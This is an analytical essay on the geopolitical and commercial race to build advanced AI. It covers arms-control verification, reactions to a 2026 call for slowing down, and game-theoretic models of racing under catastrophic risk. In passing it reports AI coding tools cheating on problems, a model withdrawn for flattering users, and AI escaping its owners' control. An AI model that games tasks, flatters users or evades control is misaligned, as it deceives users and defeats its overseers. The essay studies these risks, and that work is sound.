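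A separate danger from the race to develop AI first is a preventive attack, in which a country tries to stop a rival's AI programme before it succeeds. Mueller lists many possible targets, including data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them. The methods could include missile strikes, hacking, sabotage and assassination.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a government would launch a large attack of this kind. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, the attack might not stop the programme, and the country attacked would have nuclear weapons. These reasons carry less weight if one side can see that the other's AI is rapidly improving itself. A crisis over Taiwan could also draw AI into a war that began for other reasons, because Taiwan makes many of the world's advanced chips.

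AI doesn't yet give anyone a reason to launch a major war quickly, as railways and mobilisation plans seemed to do in 1914. But it may tempt governments to use sabotage, which could escalate. Small covert attacks are harder to deter than a major war, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

Mueller's advice on preventing such attacks resembles Jervis's advice on defensive weapons. A country can protect its data centres, build spare capacity and get better at tracing cyberattacks without alarming its rival much. If it relies on threats of retaliation instead, it needs forces that can attack, which can frighten the rival further. So some protection in AI is recognisably defensive, though much of the technology is not.

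### Why AI is hard to inspect

Arms control researchers Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Their argument rests on two features of the technology. It applies to current models as well as to AGI, which they define as AI that matches or surpasses people at most economically valuable work.

Military and civilian AI look almost the same, so an inspector would need detailed access to tell them apart. Because AI is built into so many parts of the economy and the armed forces, that access would also reveal a great deal else. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the host country's tanks and ships. But to check what an AI model was for, an inspector might need its algorithms, its training data and details of how the country used it, any of which could expose commercial secrets or military weaknesses. Governments may refuse such inspections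 even if they would all be better off with limits on AI.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make the military and civilian uses of other technologies harder to tell apart too. A network of drones that monitors crops could, with small changes, find or attack targets. A warship without a crew needs no living quarters, so a cargo ship steered by AI could carry hidden missiles and look the same as commercial ones.

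Counting chips is less useful for judging a rival's military strength than counting missiles was. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks outsiders can estimate roughly how much compute a country has, since advanced chips come from few factories and large data centres are hard to hide. But he doubts they could tell whether the chips were being used for civilian or military work. Rendall and colleagues add that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could look at the same model and disagree about which of them was stronger.

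Long-range missiles were also once hard to tell from civilian space rockets. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed both in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground. The silos were meant to help the missiles survive an attack, but they also made the two easy to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe hope that a small group of leading states and companies could deliberately make military AI similarly recognisable.

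This would remove only part of the uncertainty. Jervis was concerned with telling offence from defence, not military from civilian. If a country marked all of its military AI, its rivals would know how much it had but not whether it was for attack. The tools for protecting a computer network, for instance, have much in common with those for breaking into one. The claim that outsiders can't tell what AI is for is probably the best supported of the six.

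### A call for restraint, and two hostile readings

In September 2026 both governments had to decide how to interpret an offer to slow down. In an essay on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to pace the growth of AI capabilities and for governments to work towards coordination that included China. The heads of OpenAI and xAI said they agreed. Kumari reports that Amodei also asked Washington in the essay to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, which he thought could widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

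President Trump refused the next day. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying that he wanted to keep the lead over China "because whoever wins AI, wins". A day later he wrote of a conspiracy against AI and said that only China was happy about it. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that the United States would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate.

Others around the president were less hostile to the measures themselves. His economic adviser Kevin Hassett called Amodei's steps "actually pretty sensible", according to The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’*. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, told the companies to slow down on their own if they were frightened. But The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he also suspected "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies wanted rules that would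 hold back newer rivals.

Beijing's official reply was fairly mild. In Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development, but didn't respond directly to the idea of slowing down. The commerce ministry went further, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

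Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* quotes a commentary from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, which described the supposed plan as choking China's development first to widen the gap, then offering Beijing conditional talks about a slowdown. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms expert whom Qi interviewed, said of the American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running".

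Trump thought the call for restraint would help China, while Chinese commentators thought it was meant to hold China back. They were mostly reacting to different parts of the essay. China gains if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, but it loses if the United States also cuts off China's access to chips.

The Chinese reading may be unfair to Amodei, but it isn't foolish. An offer of restraint is reassuring only if a rival that wanted to dominate would be less likely to make it than a frightened one. The essay could have come from a company that feared losing control of its AI and wanted to slow down without letting China overtake it, or from one that wanted to dominate and to rest while someone else held China back. In the terms of the earlier example about arming, an offer that greedy and frightened rivals are equally likely to make should not change an observer's suspicion.

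Montgomery's point about concessions that require sacrifice applies here, since Amodei proposed to slow down from a position of strength, after first strengthening it. Mueller also warns that foreign audiences tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions and to trust actions over words when the two conflict. To make a more convincing offer, a country would have to give up something that a would-be hegemon would be unwilling to give up.

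None of this shows what Chinese leaders privately believed. The commerce ministry had good reason to attack chip controls whatever it thought of Amodei's motives, and Stan notes that it treated an executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Despite their public suspicion, the two governments were planning talks on frontier AI safety that same month, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

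### Does safety cost speed?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has stated the trade-off between speed and safety as policy. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". His statement shows that he believes there is a trade-off, which may be enough to affect what the armed forces do, but it doesn't show how large the trade-off is.

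Brundage argues that developers are already cutting corners to save time. In 2025 outside experts typically had between a few days and a few weeks to test a new model before release, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that companies had become more efficient at testing, but if that fully explained the shorter testing periods, they should also have been fixing more of the faults they knew about or could easily have found. Instead OpenAI had to withdraw a version of one model that flattered its users, and AI coding tools were still cheating on problems. This is reasonable evidence of haste, though commercial competition could have caused it without any contribution from China.

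Abiri, a law professor in China, disputes the idea that countries must give up safety rules to win at AI, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He says it assumes that a country's lead will last, that safety rules substantially slow innovation, and that a country that races ahead without them will end up more secure. He thinks all three assumptions are false, and that countries which act on them will arrive at "mutually assured deregulation", where each removes its safeguards and everyone is more exposed.

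His case against a lasting lead is similar to Arbel and Tokson's and has the same weak point, AI that improves itself. He argues persuasively that deregulation can make a country less secure even if it gets ahead. Terrorists could use a poorly guarded American model against Americans, and an AI that nobody could control would endanger the country that built it.

Abiri's claim that rules don't slow innovation is harder to accept. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies, and draws on research on environmental regulation, which has generally found small effects on competitiveness. But a small delay matters more when the lead is only a few months. OpenAI's two-week training pause in July 2026, for instance, gave its competitors time to catch up. If Abiri were right about all safety measures, a government could race and be careful at the same time, and the security dilemma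 would give it no reason to neglect safety. The remaining reason would be a mistaken belief that safety measures slow development.

Kreps and Brundage also disagree about speed. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks a long period of uncertainty before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. By AGI she means a system that can reason and plan by itself across many fields. Before it arrived, governments would know that something important was coming but not how close their rivals were, and they would tend to assume the worst. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AGI might then make the world safer, because governments could use it to simulate a crisis and find out how a threat would look to the other side.

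Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. Automated weapons could react to each other and start a war before anyone understood what was happening, much as automated trading programs reacted to each other and sent share prices plunging in the "flash crash" of 2010. A government that thought its rival was weeks from a decisive breakthrough might attack. The Cold War became somewhat stable only after governments had spent years developing ideas about deterrence, talking to each other and setting up ways to prevent accidents. Positions in AI can change within weeks, which leaves no time for that.

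Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect AI to advance at different speeds. Kreps puts AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expects AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since they wrote has been closer to his forecast. Kreps also assumes that governments and companies can observe a fair amount of each other's progress. She admits that a country that is open while its rival is secretive may be at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy.

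Much of the benefit Kreps describes comes from openness, which competitors could have without going faster, so Brundage has the better case on speed. But Kreps identifies a real problem with slowing down. If the two countries pace the release of their public models but can't see what each other's laboratories are doing, a slowdown would prolong the uncertainty that worries her.

### An imaginary race or a real threat

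Arbel and Tokson also object that officials who talk about a race help to create one, so that the race metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma. This objection is about where the dilemma came from more than whether it exists. A security dilemma doesn't require a race that someone can win, because two countries can make each other less safe by pursuing an advantage that neither will ever gain.

They probably overstate the metaphor's influence. China would still have to respond to American chip controls and military AI even if American officials never used the word "race" again. But their argument fits what Jervis found about 1914, when leaders made a dangerous situation worse by misjudging their own technology.

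Amodei's view of China leads to the opposite objection. According to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), he wrote that the United States and everyone else would be in "grave danger" if China got ahead in AI, and warned that Beijing could gain geopolitical dominance if only the United States restrained itself. If he is right about what China would do with a lead, Booth and Wheeler would call this a strategic challenge rather than a security dilemma. Better understanding wouldn't end it, because the Americans would already understand the danger correctly.

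This argument has some merit. Taiwan has good reason to fear a China with much better military AI, and Anthropic says it has stopped several attempts by actors linked to Beijing to misuse its models. The Chinese foreign ministry said it didn't know the details and objected to smears. Amodei runs a company that competes with Chinese developers, as one Chinese researcher pointed out in reply to his essay, but he could still be right despite that commercial interest.

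The threat has limits, though. If Fearon is right, neither country could use a lead in AI to conquer the other or force it to give up anything vital. China could also want Taiwan and still fear American dominance, especially since the White House has announced that dominance is its goal. And even a dangerous rival is no reason to build an AI that nobody can control, because losing control of an American model wouldn't protect Americans from China.

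The threat mainly affects how much either side can safely concede. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, which at present seems to mean months. Chip controls might lengthen that lead and give the companies more time to work on safety, but Beijing cites the same controls as proof that the Americans want to hold China back.

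## How a shared catastrophe changes the game between states

A country that lost control of a very capable AI system could suffer as badly as its rival. That risk makes it less valuable to build such a system first, and even two hostile governments might prefer that nobody built one. But each may still race if it expects the other to.

### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one. A country accelerates by giving less attention to risk. The report defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks, and the model assumes that exactly one country will develop it first.

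The country that gets the technology first receives A, and the other, which can adopt it later, receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the careful country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, representing misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

Against a careful rival, a country that accelerates improves its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and pays c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

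(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a stag hunt if c is larger. Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a careful country has a 25 percent chance of beating a rival that accelerates. Accelerating then adds 0.25 × 8 = 2 to the expected prize, so the game changes when c passes 2.

| What happens | Value to country 1 if c = 1 | Value to country 1 if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Only country 1 accelerates | 7 | 5 |
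| Neither accelerates | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Only country 2 accelerates | 3 | 1 |

The report's title therefore describes only half of its result. Nobody has measured A, B or c, so we can't tell from the model which half applies to the United States and China.

In both columns, the best reply to a rival that accelerates is to accelerate too. This follows from the assumption that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once the rival has accelerated, a country adds no danger by joining in, so no government in the model would hold back alone. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two hasty programmes were more dangerous than one.

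The paper also models a repeated game, in which the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives. Until it does, both earn returns from ordinary AI progress. When c = 1, accelerating against a careful rival brings a net gain of 1 if AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10 percent a round, mutual care is stable as long as it earns at least about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, mutual care has to earn at least 1 more per round. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer. It is also doubtful that care earns more before AGI arrives, given how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from its newest models.

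### The case against the label

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, argues that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if catastrophe is unlikely. A government that thinks its own AI could well destroy it has no reason to build that AI once its rival has stopped. The essay is responding to a commentator's claim that "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button," which is how people who think the race can't be stopped often reason.

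Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*. They assume, as advocates of racing do, that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

An AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's if it escaped control. For one country to gain a decisive advantage, its AI's abilities would have to jump before rivals could catch up or interfere, and a sudden jump leaves the least time to develop ways to control it. Rivals who saw such a project coming might attack its data centres. They might hold off if they could steal the technology and keep pace, but then the leader would have no decisive advantage. Even a successful project would give a few people in the winning country enough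 power to make a coup much easier, which would undermine the purpose of racing if that purpose was to protect democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the game is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. They don't derive these numbers from probabilities, so their argument is stronger on the dangers of racing than on how a government would weigh those dangers against defeat.

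One of their own examples shows why a government might build superintelligence anyway. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds, with human survival at stake. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build instead, and it considers Chinese military dominance as bad as extinction. It then does better by building. If inspections convinced it that the chance of China building was below 10 percent, it would do better by holding back.

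The answer also changes if defeat is bad but not as bad as extinction. Suppose it is a third as bad, and a Chinese project would also have a 10 percent chance of escaping control. Holding back is then as bad as a 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓) = 8 percent chance of extinction, which is better than 10 percent. This leaves out whatever the United States would gain by winning. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme position on the same question when he said, of the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind.

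### A worked example with three games

The essay's model can be extended so that each country that races adds a danger of its own. Suppose that winning is worth 10, a catastrophe costs both countries 100, and losing to the rival costs L. If both stop, both get 0. Each project that goes ahead has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and the two risks are independent. The payoffs to country A are:

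- If only A races: 10(1 − p) − 100p
- If only B races: −L(1 − p) − 100p
- If both race: (1 − p)² × (10 − L)/2 − 100 × [1 − (1 − p)²]

The last line assumes that each country has an even chance of winning if neither project goes wrong. The table uses L = 50, so defeat is half as bad as catastrophe.

| What happens | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A races | 4.5 | −12 | −45 |
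| Both race | −27.8 | −48.8 | −80 |
| Only B races | −52.5 | −60 | −75 |
| **Game** | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Each prefers to stop whatever the other does |

At 5 percent, A does better by racing, whatever B does. At 20 percent, A prefers to stop if B stops and race if B races. At 50 percent, A prefers to stop even if B races, because a second project would add more danger than it removed.

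The prisoner's dilemma ends where 10(1 − p) = 100p, at a probability of 9.1 percent. The cost of defeat, L, doesn't appear in this equation because a country can't be defeated by a rival that has stopped. It does affect the second boundary, where p = (10 + L)/(210 − L).

| Cost of losing to the rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Each prefers to stop whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|---|
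| 20 | p below 9.1% | 9.1% to 15.8% | Above 15.8% |
| 50 | p below 9.1% | 9.1% to 37.5% | Above 37.5% |
| 100 | p below 9.1% | Above 9.1% | Never |

A government that considers defeat as bad as catastrophe will always race if its rival does, however dangerous the technology. But if the risk of catastrophe is above 9.1 percent, even that government would rather stop if it were sure its rival would too.

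How confident a country must be that its rival will stop matters more than what the game is called. When the loss from defeat is L = 50 and the risk is 10 percent, the game is already a stag hunt, but a country does better by stopping only if it is more than 95 percent confident that its rival will stop too. At a 20 percent risk, 48 percent confidence is enough, though this rises to 75 percent if the loss from defeat is 100. According to the essay, a treaty in a stag hunt strictly needs no enforcement, because neither side wants to cheat if the other complies. That is correct, but when the risk is barely high enough to make the game a stag hunt, a small doubt about the rival is enough to restart the race.

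The third game exists only if a second project adds to the danger. If only the winner's AI matters, as in the essay's basic model, a country whose rival races might as well race too. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, studies a similar choice, where two parties each decide whether to let AI design its own successors. He also finds that if the dangers don't add up, a large enough risk makes this choice a stag hunt, but if they do, the same risk makes going ahead harmful even to the party that does it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper, likewise finds that adding cumulative risks to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

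I would be wrong to treat the dangers as wholly separate or wholly shared.

Two projects built with similar methods would probably share some flaws, but each could also fail through its own mistakes, so the real boundary probably lies between the two versions.

### When one country is ahead

The example treats the two countries as equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one to be ahead. In its model, a country that wins by racing to superintelligence runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk but makes winning less likely. The harm from a catastrophe is expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

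Suppose that the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Under the formulas, two evenly matched countries race when the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt, and above 8.9 times, each country pauses whatever the other does. Both thresholds fall if winning brings a smaller advantage over the loser.

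When one country is ahead, it may pause while the other races. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. If a catastrophe would be about 1.4 to 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good, the leader pauses even if the laggard races, and the laggard races even if the leader pauses. The leader has a good chance of winning without taking risks, but the laggard's best hope of winning is to take them.

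This suggests that the United States, as the leader, has more reason to pause than China does. But the model understates how much pausing hurts a country's chance of winning. In the model, a leader with that 88 percent chance would still win 62 percent of the time if it paused while the laggard raced. When the American lead is only months, a long pause would probably reduce its chance by more than that.

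### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, even an enormous shared catastrophe won't stop it. He compares the country that deploys AGI first with the one that follows. Let V be the value of AGI, π the probability that it stays under control, D the cost of catastrophe to each country and I the leader's investment. If the follower gets none of the prize, the payoffs are

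leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I.

Suppose V is 25, π is 80 percent, D is 100 and I is 10. The leader expects 20 − 20 − 10 = −10 and the follower expects −20, so both lose, but the leader loses 10 less. If D doubles to 200, they expect −30 and −40, and leading is still better by 10.

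If the damage from a catastrophe, D, is 100, a country prefers leading to following once the prize is worth more than 12.5, but leading has a positive expected value only when the prize is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because countries in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A larger catastrophe widens the region, which runs from 12.5 to 62.5 when D is 200.

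Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive if its rival refrains too, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. In the AGI race he describes, waiting doesn't protect anyone, so he expects that a serious but survivable AI accident would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

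The result depends on several assumptions:

- If one country waits, the other deploys at the same moment, so waiting doesn't buy time for safety research.
- Both countries' AIs are equally likely to stay under control.
- A catastrophe hurts both countries equally.
- The loser gets almost nothing if the AI works.

The first assumption matters most. In the example, the leader's −10 is better than the follower's −20 but worse than the 0 that both would get if neither deployed. Tan leaves out the outcome where neither deploys because he assumes the race has begun. He says the RAND model describes countries before a race, when they can still choose restraint. But the same cancellation occurs in the RAND model once country 2 has accelerated, since country 1 then gains 2 by following, whether c is 1 or 3. The two papers therefore disagree more about whether mutual restraint is still possible than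 about the payoffs.

Unequal safety also changes the result. If a country thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of staying under control and its rival's has only 70 percent, its expected loss from following rises from 20 to 30, and its advantage from leading doubles to 20. The size of the catastrophe now matters, but a larger one makes the country hurry more. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it resembles the reasons some developers give for staying at the frontier. If the country instead gave its rival's AI a 90 percent chance, leading would bring no advantage.

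Sharing the prize would also help. With D at 100, a binding promise to give the loser 40 percent would keep either country from deploying until AGI was worth 62.5, the point at which deployment would benefit the two countries together. But the loser probably could not enforce such a promise against a winner with decisive military superiority.

### Whether a race leaves time for safety research

All these models take the chance of catastrophe as given or tie it to a simple choice of pace. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines how a race could raise that chance. Advocates of racing sometimes say that speed does little harm to safety research. They argue that researchers need advanced models both to study and to help with the work, so slower progress in AI would slow safety research too.

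Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that progress in safety should be judged by how much safety research people finish before AI reaches each new level of ability. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Competition also draws people and AI labour into capability research. So even if safety research advances more each year, it may be further behind when AI reaches a dangerous level of ability.

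Much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous. Such tests are useful mainly if someone can stop when the results are bad, and a country determined to win may not stop. Some protections, such as new laws or an agreement that keeps the loser of a race from starting a war, would be slow to put in place even with excellent AI assistance.

This argument convincingly shows the direction of the effect but not its size. AI that did most safety research itself might do a lot of work quickly, but people would still have to decide whether to trust the results. Nobody knows how much work the hardest problems need, so racing is only safe if they need relatively little.

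Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoffs to show how their argument weakens the prisoner's dilemma. They begin with 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. They cut the mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and racing alone to 3 because they doubt that winning would bring complete dominance. With these payoffs, a country still loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and it gains by racing if its rival races. But they don't reduce the payoff for racing alone to account for the danger of a hasty project, which would exist even without a second racer. Any such reduction would turn the game into a stag hunt. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, which is the case Tan examines.

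### What the two governments believe

Estimates of the risk fall on both sides of the boundary in the worked example. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. The boundary is lower if a catastrophe would be worse. If a catastrophe were 100 times as bad as winning is good, instead of the 10 times assumed in the example, the prisoner's dilemma would end at a risk of about 1 percent.

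Governments' views of defeat are at least as important. If Fearon is right that a lead in AI would not overcome a nuclear deterrent, losing the race would be far less bad than a catastrophe, and a government would need less trust in its rivals to stop racing. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" suggests he sees it differently.

Roussel and colleagues think concern about losing control is rising and that a moratorium may be closer to governments' interests than people assume. They cite opinion polls, open letters from researchers, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. But the polls and letters reflect the views of the public and researchers rather than governments, and the declaration predates the White House's decision to make dominance its goal.

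The two governments may also disagree about the risks, and Abraham and colleagues leave this possibility out of their model. Even people with similar aims find it hard to agree on them. At an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI in October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI improve itself. The members were all sceptical, but their conditions ranged from fixing computer security weaknesses to making sure that AI didn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks they differed so much because they were imagining different outcomes.

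Suppose that in the worked example, with L = 50, A puts the risk at 5 percent and B puts it at 20 percent. A races whatever B does. B would stop if A did, but it knows that A won't, so it races too, for an expected payoff of −48.8 instead of the −60 it would expect from stopping. B could try to persuade A that the risk is higher, but A may take the warning as a trick to slow it down, much as officials in Washington and Beijing distrusted Amodei's call for restraint.

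## Why competing firms choose less safety than they would jointly prefer

A company that loses a race usually survives in some form. It can sell itself to a competitor or switch to a less ambitious product, and if it goes bankrupt, its staff can find other jobs. A state that loses a war may not get a second chance. Jervis traced the security dilemma mainly to the fear of being exploited, so it should be weaker between firms than between states. But a developer that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for rented chips and servers, as Anthropic does, is more vulnerable. Its position is closer to that of Metternich's Austria, which was exposed to its rivals, than to that of Britain, which was protected by the Channel.

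Firms also have different goals from states that only want to be safe. Such a state has little to gain from exploiting a peaceful neighbour, but a company can take customers from a careful rival, and its shareholders expect it to. Glaser would call such a company greedy, and greedy competitors are more likely to face a prisoner's dilemma than a stag hunt.

The biggest difference between firms and states is that a government can make firms keep their promises. So far, governments have mostly chosen not to. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models, but most such efforts are voluntary and only a few jurisdictions are turning them into law. Governments can also hinder cooperation, since firms that agreed on a common pace of development might violate competition law.

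### Capabilities as offence, safety as defence

Alex Ray's post *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis' Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* applies Jervis's two variables to AI developers, treating capabilities as offence and safety as defence. The offence-defence balance is then whether a developer gets ahead by investing in capabilities or in safety, and distinguishability is whether outsiders can tell which of the two it is investing in.

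| | Capabilities bring the advantage | Safety brings the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can't tell them apart** | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but rivals may settle into a peaceful balance |
| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No dilemma, and others get warning of a developer that races | Doubly stable |

Ray thinks AI fits the doubly dangerous case. The evidence on spending is consistent with this view, since developers earn most from their newest models and outsiders can't tell safety research from capability research.

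Ray also thinks the analogy is weak and doubts that it is a valuable strategic insight. It fails in at least one important way, because a fortress protects only the country that builds it, while a developer that avoids losing control of its AI also protects its rivals. Since much of the benefit of safety work goes to others, developers have a reason to skimp that fortress builders don't. This hazard externality would exist even if nobody cared about winning.

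### Two forces in one example

A small example with invented numbers separates the hazard externality from the contest for the prize. Firms A and B each divide their research compute between capabilities and safety. If A puts a share x into capabilities and B puts in a share y, A's payoff is

8x + 16 × [½ + (x − y)/2] − 10(x² + y²).

The first term is what A earns from better models regardless of what B does. The second is a prize worth 16, such as leadership of the market, which A is more likely to win if it puts more into capabilities than B. The third is the expected loss from a catastrophe that would cost each firm 100. A firm's chance of causing one is proportional to the square of its capability share, reaching 10 percent if it puts everything into capabilities.

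Suppose the firms start by putting 20 percent into capabilities and 80 percent into safety. If A moves one more percentage point into capabilities, it gains 0.08 in earnings and 0.08 in expected prize but loses 0.04 from the extra danger. B loses 0.04 from the extra danger and 0.08 from its lower chance of winning. Overall, A gains 0.12 and B loses 0.12, so together they gain nothing. A still makes the move because it ignores B's losses.

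| What each firm responds to | Safety share of research compute | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forces | 20% | 12.8% | 1.6 |
| Hazard externality only (a lottery awards the prize) | 60% | 3.2% | 8.0 |
| Contest only (each firm compensates the other for the danger it adds) | 60% | 3.2% | 8.0 |
| Neither (the firms choose together) | 80% | 0.8% | 8.8 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma. If firm B stays at 80 percent safety while firm A drops to 20, A's payoff is 12.4 and B's is −2. If both drop to 20, each has the same even chance of winning the prize as when both were at 80. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same outcome among AI companies, which all invest less in safety than they would prefer and end up in much the same relative positions.

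It is hard to say how much of the problem each force causes, because each makes the other worse and the answer depends on which is removed first. In the example, removing the contest first raises the safety share from 20 percent to 60 percent, which closes two-thirds of the gap between 20 and 80. If the firms already compensate each other for danger, removing the contest raises the share only from 60 percent to 80 percent, or one-third of that gap.

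### The 2013 model

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

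A team that builds a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anybody's ability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has just made its own AI more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

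s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Enmity of 1** | 50% | 80% |
| **Enmity of 0.5** | 0% | 60% |

More teams mean more danger because each has a smaller chance of winning by being careful, and so less to lose by cutting corners. Enmity between teams adds danger because it makes losing worse. When μ is high, ability mostly decides the winner, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. Doubling μ has the same effect as halving enmity.

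Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk, though. If each team knows its own ability but not its rivals', only weak teams take risks, and in a large field a weak team is unlikely to win. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

In the model, speed only helps a team beat its rivals, so every team chooses full safety when there is no enmity between them. Only the winner's AI can go wrong, so a reckless team that loses harms nobody. Real developers, however, earn money from faster progress even when they don't lead, and an AI from the second-placed company could also escape control.

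### More firms, and racing at a loss

In the 2013 model, a team could choose any level of safety if it gave up enough points. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm instead divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but slows the firm down.

They first hold the industry's total resources fixed and divide them among more firms. If 100,000 chips belong to five firms instead of two, the five together put more of them into speed and fewer into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. A fixed total is a fair assumption over a year or two, because the output of chip factories limits what anyone can buy. Over longer periods, a new firm may attract investors who pay for new factories and data centres, which increases the total.

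*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written a year earlier by one of the three, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, each competitor chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make a competitor stronger, but loosening them past an unknown threshold destroys everybody. The danger depends only on the loosest restrictions anyone chooses, so a competitor that is stricter than its rivals gives up strength without making anyone safer. All of them end up equally loose, at a level that depends only on the competitor that values winning most.

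Two competitors are usually the worst case in this model. If prizes are in proportion to strength, loosening restrictions by 1 percent raises a competitor's chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points when there are two, 0.22 when there are three and 0.16 when there are five. In a crowded field a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner. (This holds when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe.)

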